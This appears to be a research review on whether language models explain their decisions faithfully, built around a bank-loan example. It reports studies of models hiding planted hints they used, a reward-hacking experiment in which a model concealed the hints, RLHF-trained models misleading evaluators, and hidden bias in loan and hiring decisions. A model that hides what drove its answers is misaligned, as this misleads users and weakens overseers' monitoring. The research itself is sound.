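# Whether language models can say truthfully why they decided and which data they used

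## What counts as a faithful account

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to make or prepare decisions, then ask the same models why a decision was made and which documents or facts affected it. Researchers test whether the replies are true mainly by changing the model's input and seeing whether the decision changes.

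Suppose a bank gives a model a 300-page loan file containing payslips, tax returns, bank statements, a house valuation and letters. The model refuses the loan. The loan officer asks why, and the model writes "income too low".

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and its stated reason is the applicant's low income. The reason is convincing, since banks refuse people for low income every day, and the loan officer can check the payslips to see whether the file supports it. But reading the file can't show whether the income made the difference, so that the same file with better payslips would have got the loan. Even if the income is low, the model may have refused because of an old default on page 212, the applicant's postcode, or a remark in one of the letters.

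Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that many researchers had treated as one. An account is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it matches the process behind the decision. The loan officer's account is faithful if it correctly states what the decision depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. Katie Matton and colleagues found something close to this in hiring, according to MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?* GPT-3.5 rated female nursing candidates above male ones even when the researchers swapped the genders, but its explanations attributed the ratings to age, skills and traits.

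### Support and cause

Citations show most clearly that a source can support an answer without having caused it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model along with the question. In its example, the question is what the capital of Germany is, one document states that it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. The citation is correct, but the model could have produced the same answer and citation by answering from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retains from training, and then attaching a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

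*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used a test devised by Wallat and colleagues to provoke post-rationalization, in which a model cites a passage because it resembles the answer rather than because the answer came from it. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations followed the pasted words; on a set drawn from the web, about 3% did. Three versions of the model whose training had rewarded correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but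 they measured how often matching words can draw a citation away from the right passage. This is good evidence that the model sometimes cites by resemblance, but a less direct measure of how often it does so when nobody has altered the documents.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) provides the terms for the two relations. A corroborative source supports a statement, and a contributive source causes the model to produce it. The paper applied "contributive" to training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies it to the documents a model receives with the question. Support does not depend on the model, since the same pages would support the same sentence from any other author. So the officer who checks the payslips is learning about the applicant and hasn't yet learned anything about the model.

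### Exposure and influence

A model's prompt is the text it receives for one decision, which here consists of the bank's instructions, the file and the question. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words. The context window is the most text that a model can process at once. Anthropic, another developer, estimates that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, so the loan file would be about 120,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of a million tokens, enough for eight such files.

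All 300 pages can therefore be in the model's input when it decides. This is exposure, and it shows only that a page could have affected the answer. An input has influence if the answer would have been different without it. Researchers test for influence by removing the input and running the model again, which they call ablation. If they instead change the input in one or a few respects, the altered version is called a counterfactual.

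One rerun is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use four. When a model gives the answer that a piece of information points to, they remove the information and run the model four times. They count the information as influential if the model repeats its answer at most once, and as non-influential if it does so three or four times. If it does so twice, they leave the case unscored. For the loan, the officer would remove the payslips, run the model four times and count the refusals.

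Under this definition, information that only strengthens a decision has no influence. If the applicant has a low income and an old default, and either is enough for a refusal, removing just one doesn't change the decision. The test therefore finds that neither had any influence. It can also miss the influence of repeated information, since the salary may also appear on the tax return and the application form. Removing several items together solves this, but in a 300-page file it is hard to know which ones to remove.

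Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that removal tests suit language models at all, because outputs vary between runs, a missing comma can flip an answer, and a model may fall back on what it learned in training once the relevant text is gone. The first two problems are noise, which researchers can measure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that noise switched answers in about 1% to 5% of cases, while the hints they planted mostly switched 10% to 30%. The third problem is partly informative, because if the model still refuses when the file contains no trace of the applicant's income, "income too low" was probably not the reason.

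A source report is a model's own statement of which inputs its answer depended on, for instance "payslips, pages 14 to 20". Leaving out an input that influenced the answer is an omission, and naming one that had no influence is a false attribution. Zhou and colleagues count both as errors. Both need to count because a model that always named every page would never omit an input, but its reports would give the officer no useful information.

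### Why fluency is no evidence

A self-explanation is a model's statement of why it gave an answer. The model generates it like any other text, by writing what fits the text before it. An explanation such as "income too low" fits almost any refused loan, whether or not income was the reason.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Because it comes first, readers easily assume it is the reasoning that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought base a method or a safety claim on this assumption. But the steps in the text can validly lead to the answer without being the steps the model took, as *State over Tokens* (2025) also points out. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The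 model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size.

Haiku's account identified the right inputs but misdescribed the method. A loan officer can tolerate that kind of error more easily than a wrong account of which facts counted. Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to include only the factors that mattered and how they affected the answer, not every internal computation. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that anyone looking for counterexamples to any method of explanation would find them, because explanations simplify. They asked researchers to establish the models, tasks and inputs for which an account is faithful enough to use.

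Readers cannot judge from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg observed, people who could already tell how the model decides would not need the explanation, so human ratings of explanations measure plausibility. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used counterfactuals to establish which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one, then asked people to identify it. People picked the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the text gives fair clues to which steps mattered when the final answer is wrong, but hardly any when it is right.

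Explanations mainly make readers more confident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. When people saw the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. A model's argument can also persuade people when the model was assigned the position it defends. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against given answers to common-sense questions. Arguments for a wrong answer raised people's ratings of its plausibility by almost half a point out of five, and arguments against the right answer lowered its rating by more than a point.

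In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) call a model's reasoning text persuasive and uninformative, but their evidence that it is uninformative is weaker than they suggest. They gave people exam problems that were too hard for them, along with model answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted 57.3% of the answers shown alone and 64.5% of those shown with reasoning text. Of the answers they accepted, 47.3% were wrong without the reasoning and 41.9% with it, so the reasoning seems to have carried some information about correctness, though with 25 people in each group it is hard to be sure.

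Training, like readers' tastes, can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. Developers commonly tune models on human judgements or on scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates those judgements. In both cases, the judge sees only the text, not what caused the answer. In an example from Chua and Evans, a question includes the remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and the model switches to B. One response admits to deferring to the professor and looks muddled, while another invents a factual case for B and looks competent. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score such pairs in place of a reward model, it preferred the response that hid the influence in 63% to 71% of comparisons, excluding ties. This evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the reward models that developers use. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes the same mechanism, in which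 a model earns reward for appearing to follow the rules, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns more generally that the demand for user-friendly explanations may make them less faithful.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on a reward that imitated human judgements. The model answered reading questions correctly about as often as before, but evaluators with limited time accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The experiment tested arguments that an answer is right, not accounts of what caused it, but the pressure to sound right is the same for both. A fluent explanation may still be true, but its fluency is not evidence that it is.

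### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, went further, arguing that such statements cannot describe the mechanism at all. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the first output. If the model cannot access that information while writing the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it, and asking for the answer and explanation in one prompt does not help. Sarkar proposed calling these texts "exoplanations", because they are external to what they explain, but granted that they can still help a person think critically about an answer.

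The argument depends on that "if". Experiments can test whether a model still has access to anything about how it produced an answer. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) report cases in which it does seem to have some access. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who restate the argument, say only that genuine introspection is "unlikely".

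Sarkar's conclusion also does not establish that self-explanations are false. An account is faithful if it correctly states what the decision depended on, however the model arrived at it. Someone who had watched the model refuse loans to a hundred low earners could correctly say "income too low" without access to its parameters, and a model might do the same from general knowledge of how lending works. Sarkar's argument is a reason to be suspicious of self-explanations, but researchers have to measure how often they are true.

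### What the tests compare

Even a faithful explanation only describes a decision, whereas a constraint imposed from outside the model's own text limits it. The bank could remove the postcode from the file before the model receives it, so that the postcode cannot influence the model, whatever the model writes afterwards. It could also have a separate program allow a refusal only when the income falls below a published threshold.

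Researchers test a model's explanation by comparing it with other evidence of how the model decides. In a cue test, they add a note to an applicant's file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, select the cases in which the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the note. In a prediction test, they compare the explanation with the model's next decisions. If "income too low" is faithful, reading it should help someone predict what the model would decide if the salary were higher. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents evidence that explanations do help with such predictions. When a model reports which sources it used, researchers compare the report with what the model does when a source is removed or, for a large prompt, with estimates of how much each passage contributed. Other tests compare a model's explanation with its internal activity or with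 preferences that researchers have trained into it.

Agents are models that work through many steps and open files for themselves, so researchers can compare an agent's account with the log of what it opened. The log can prove that an agent never opened the payslips it cites, but not that payslips it did open affected its decision.

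## Planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it

In a cue test, such as the one with the branch manager's note, researchers add the influence themselves, so they know what a faithful explanation would have to include. Most published tests use exam questions, which have known answers and are plentiful.

Researchers ask a question and record the model's answer, say C. They pick another option, say B, add a cue that points to it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B, and ask again. If the model still answers C, they drop the question, because the cue had no influence and a faithful explanation need not mention it. If the model switches to B, they keep the question and look for the cue in the model's text. This gives a mention rate:

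mention rate = (switches to the cued answer in which the text mentions the cue) ÷ (all switches to the cued answer)

If the cue changes the model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and the model mentions the cue in 50 of those 200 cases, the rate is 25%, because the other 800 questions are excluded.

The choice of questions affects the result. If the cue points to the right answer on a question that the model first got wrong, the model may get it right on the second attempt without using the cue, and the test will then score its silence about the cue as an omission. *CRoS* (2026) avoids this by planting wrong hints on questions that the model answers correctly without them. It also uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing. Weak cues can also produce false omissions. If a cue appears to move 5% of answers, but 1% would have moved to the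 same option by chance, then the cue had no influence in a fifth of the cases that the test keeps, and the model was right not to mention it in those.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose answers followed a pattern in their position, or attributed a suggested answer to an authority. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

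### Hints given to reasoning models

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a cue test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The six types of hint included a professor's opinion, invented metadata containing the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

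Anthropic also trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions with wrong hints and rewarded it for choosing the hinted answers. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model must choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint. Because the reward depended on the answer, the model gained nothing by saying why it had chosen it. Rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems raised the rate of mentioning hints at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

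Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models with published parameters. Across 41,832 runs on 498 multiple-choice questions, mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young used different prompts, a different version of R1 and a different way of recognising a mention, so the higher rate does not show that R1 had improved.

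The method used to recognise a mention can greatly change the measured rate of mentions. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. Searching for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to read the texts that the search had missed raised it to 82.6%. Having Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer gave 69.7%. The methods disagreed most about hints that offered somebody's opinion, where the panel method found mentions in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. A model can mention a professor's view without giving it as a reason, for example by saying that it will work the problem out independently and then arguing for the professor's answer on other grounds.

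Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct. For a loan officer who wants to know what the decision depended on, the question put to Claude Sonnet 4 is more relevant than a search for phrases, though the verdicts are themselves a language model's reading of a text. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Mention rates from different studies therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

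A loan officer may also see only the final answer, not the reasoning text before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words associated with the hint in 10,506 cases where the 12 models had followed one. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, in the reasoning alone in 55.4%, in the answer alone in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 hints, and its reasoning contained the words in 93.0% of those cases, but its answers never did. Qwen3.5-27B included the words in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

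| Kind of hint | Mentioned (phrase search and panel) | Given as a reason (Claude Sonnet 4) | In the reasoning but not the answer (word search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| A previous answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Information about the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| Unauthorised information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 62.7% |

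Young calls the word search behind the last column conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also count accidental matches. The words included "source", "pattern", "sequence" and "evaluation", which might appear in reasoning about an ordinary science question. Accidental matches are also more likely in the reasoning texts because they usually run to thousands of tokens. The 55.4% is therefore a rough figure. The absence of any matches in 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B is harder to explain this way, since accidental matches would have turned up in at least a few answers too.

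The newest models still sometimes follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, each on 60 questions that the model could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts. They measured how often a model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, then subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The low figure for GPT-OSS-120B is compatible with Young's result, because Dhoot and Hao looked for the hint in the reasoning, where Young had usually found it too. GPT-5.5 was moderately likely to follow a hint but the least likely of the 11 to mention one it had followed. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often and was in the middle of the range for mentioning them.

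Wrong hints make a cleaner test, but they may overstate how often models mention hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A hint that conflicts with the model's own working gives it a conflict to write about, whereas a helpful hint may go unmentioned. Most of what a bank puts in a loan file is true and meant to help, so a model may mention it less often than these tests suggest.

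### Tests without planted hints

A cue such as a professor's opinion on whether to approve the loan rarely appears in a loan file, so some researchers have used ordinary questions and applications to look for influences that models don't mention.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. They removed pairs of questions for which the same answer could be right both times, which left 4,834 pairs on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. A model that answers "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, has contradicted itself, so at least one of its arguments is wrong.

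One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered "no". It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second. In other pairs, models changed the facts, such as by giving the same film different release dates.

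Arcuschin and colleagues ran each question ten times and set three conditions to separate a systematic lean from random mistakes. Accuracy on the two questions in a pair had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a short chain of thought, on 2 of the 4,834 pairs, or 0.04%. Claude's rate was slightly higher when it was allowed a much longer chain of thought, because it invented reasons on some questions that it had otherwise declined to answer.

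These percentages cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's far worse result for the same Claude model, which left out the hint in 75% of cases. Anthropic divided by the cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the great majority on which the model had no reason to contradict itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can therefore rarely contradict itself and still often fail to mention what changed its answer.

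A contradictory pair also doesn't show why the two answers conflict. The order of the names may affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the model leans towards an answer first and then argues for it. They found that a model's internal activity partly encoded this lean before the model wrote any reasoning, though they call the evidence preliminary. Either way, someone who read only one of the two arguments would not learn that the order of the names had affected the answer.

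Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, examined decisions much closer to the bank's. They had seven models choose job candidates to interview, loans to approve and students to admit, and built a pipeline to find details that changed these decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. It works as follows:

1. The pipeline sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and shows three from each group to a language model. That model proposes factors that might matter, such as gender, religion or writing style, without seeing any decisions.
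2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. Another check discards factors whose edits would change something else as well. This removed 42% of the proposed factors.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, starting with a small sample of applications that doubles at each stage.
4. The pipeline drops any factor that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differ. It reports the factors that remain if their effect is statistically significant.

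The pipeline uses McNemar's test, which counts only the applications whose two versions received different decisions. Let b be the number approved only with the factor and c the number approved only without it. If the factor has no effect, the differences are random, and b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). Suppose that, out of 2,500 loans, the model approves 140 only with the factor and 60 only without it. The statistic is then 80² ÷ 200, or 32, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Because some factors would appear significant by chance when many are tested, the pipeline also divides the 5% by the number of factors it tests. The effect size is the difference between the two approval rates, which in this example is 80 ÷ 2,500, or 3.2 percentage points.

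The pipeline found effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Models that favoured one gender without saying so always favoured women, and those that favoured an ethnic or racial group always favoured the minority. Two of Google's Gemma models also approved more loans for applicants who wrote formally or showed good English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. A loan officer who checked that explanation against the file would have found that the ratio was correct.

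This is strong evidence that explanations can leave out factors that affect realistic decisions, though the individual effects are less certain. A third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and an edit meant to change only an applicant's gender may change something else, for example by making a name unusual for the person's occupation. To test the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a Gemma model hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants without saying so, and the pipeline found 34 of the 40 biases. The pipeline is less suited to catching false denials, because if a model writes that an applicant's heritage is irrelevant but lets it affect the decision, the denial counts as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often called such factors irrelevant, so its short list of unmentioned factors may make its explanations look better than they are.

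The pipeline also can't show what decided an individual applicant's case, because the model ruled on each version only once and any single change in its decision may be noise. In the example of 2,500 loans, if the 60 changes in the rarer direction are noise, then about 60 of the 140 in the other direction probably are too. The factor would then have decided about 80 cases, and leaving it out of the explanation would have been correct in the other 120.

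### What silence about a cue shows

In all these tests, researchers count it as a fault if an explanation doesn't mention an influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they tested three small models, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the hint, which is the usual result. For two of the models, however, of the failing explanations they could examine, at least half mostly passed a different test, which showed that they contained reasoning that affected the answer. In that test, the model is made to unlearn a step of the reasoning, and the explanation passes if the answer changes.

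Zaman and Srivastava's other main evidence is weaker. For one model, the chance that at least one text mentioned a professor's hint rose to almost 90% after 16 attempts, though it stayed below 50% for the other two. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the texts are incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, whatever the reason it usually omits the hint. More attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

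Their distinction matters to someone asking whether the reasoning text is a sham, but less to the loan officer, who gets one explanation and wants to know whether the manager's note changed the decision. If it did, an explanation that leaves out the note is incomplete, even if everything else in it is true.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so its failure to mention such an easy cue shows little about what it would do with information that takes several steps to use. Anthropic had acknowledged the same limit, noting that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought.

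METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. One clue was an email containing a brainteaser and a note that the answer to the mathematics problem was the brainteaser's solution plus 4. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought, and found three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

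That is a far better record than in any of the hint studies, but METR used a more lenient standard. A text passed if it showed every major step of working out the clue, even if it misstated where the clue came from, such as by attributing the calculation to a dream, in METR's example. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The lenient standard suits METR's purpose of letting developers detect bad behaviour. A second model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue. The standard suits a source report less well, because a loan officer could read a correct calculation of the applicant's average salary and still be told that the figures came from the payslips when they came from a letter.

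Dhoot and Hao's results support METR's main point. When a hint required a calculation, models that followed it wrote the calculation out. They gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint about as rarely as they gave that answer with no hint. When models did not follow a hint, Dhoot and Hao could not tell whether they had failed to work it out or had declined to use it. Difficulty also depended on the model. Most of the 11 models needed a chain of thought to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they will be able to use more information without writing about it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour, including by reading its reasoning, are weakening,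 some faster than they had expected.

Much of what could improperly sway a loan decision is easy in METR's sense, because a model can take in a postcode, a foreign name or a note from the branch manager without a scratchpad. It might need one to reconcile twelve payslips with a tax return. METR's findings therefore offer the most reassurance about the parts of the explanation that a loan officer could check by redoing the sums, and the least about the influences that are hardest to spot by reading the file.

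Cue tests also need models that follow cues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time and kept trying to solve the mathematics, and Anthropic had a similar difficulty testing Claude Opus 4. METR used a prompt that made the models use the clues, but it calls the prompt rather unnatural and recognised that it might also make them mention the clues more often. A bank would want a model to ignore a bad cue, but researchers then have little to measure. If a model follows a hint on 10 questions out of 500, its mention rate is based on only those ten cases, and several of them may be noise. Even with plenty of cases, the rate measures how often a model fails to mention a cue it used, but not how often it cites a factor that didn't affect its answer.

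## Testing whether an explanation predicts the next decision

A prediction test checks whether the explanation as a whole helps someone anticipate what the model does with similar cases, whereas a cue test looks only for one known influence. If a model refuses a loan and gives "income too low" as the reason, a loan officer who believes it should expect the model to approve the same file with a higher salary, and to refuse it again if only the postcode changes. Running the model on both altered files shows whether the officer was right.

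*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the observer reads the explanation and then predicts the decision on the original case. This test is too easy for most self-explanations, since a reason such as "income too low" already reveals the refusal.

### What reading the explanation adds

An observer may predict well without any explanation, because small changes often leave a decision as it was and because anyone who knows about lending can guess what matters. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore had other language models make each prediction twice, without the explanation and with it. They divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

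gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized simulatability gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, 30 were wrong without the explanations and 21 with them, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

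The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, the model read a short description of a person and predicted one fact, such as whether the person had heart disease, would soon leave a job or had opened a deposit account after a bank's marketing call. The seventh contained dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. For the six datasets about people, both cases in a pair were existing records that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoided incoherent cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a description of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

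Explanations from all 18 models helped the five predictor models. The gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
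| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The gain depended more on the subject of the decision than on the model. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. All four Gemma models had negative gains on the dilemmas, so an observer would have predicted their decisions better without the explanations. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%.

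For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues also found that the explanation written for the user improved predictions more than the chain of thought did, although the chain of thought was more than five times as long. In Young's hint studies, however, hints were mentioned far more often in the reasoning text than in the answer. The chain of thought may be more useful for finding one particular influence, and the explanation for identifying the main reasons for a decision.

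### How much the model adds about itself

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible account of why someone could have heart disease would help predictors as much as the model's own explanation. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger.

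In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, and Claude's focused on her low pay for her age and education. In the changed case, she had a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

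Most cases were not like this one. A model's own explanations improved predictions only slightly more than outside ones did, by between 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. For GPT-5, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with outside ones. In every model family, outside explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Some of that gain may have little to do with the reasons given. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many reversals. When the decision stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%, but any firm argument for the original answer might have that effect. The overall gain shows that explanations are useful to a predictor, but only the difference of a few points is evidence that a model adds something about itself. Mayne and colleagues suggest that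 the models may be introspecting or may have learned about their own behaviour in training.

The gain also depends on the reader. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 to 12, because the stronger ones already predicted well without help. Hong and Roth saw the same pattern on general-knowledge questions, where explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The people in their study also predicted better with explanations. But the gain varies so much between readers that a figure measured with language models may not hold for a loan officer.

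Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can also predict well while barely using the explanation. They had language models predict the labels that smaller text classifiers would assign. The classifier had mislabeled half the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. Predictors that were given only the task and the label names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed the scores little. When the researchers hid the label names to force the predictors to rely on the explanations, the best-scoring "explanation" was one that only revealed which hidden label was which.

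Mayne and colleagues subtract the predictor's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, so the score excludes what the predictor could already guess. The gain can still be low because the predictor overlooked useful information. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors and including more cases in which the tested model errs, since general knowledge helps predictors least in those cases.

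### Misleading explanations and random decisions

The last column of the table gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them. This share ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the models they list. Their calculation may include cases in which the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation, so the share is probably an upper estimate of how often the explanation caused the errors.

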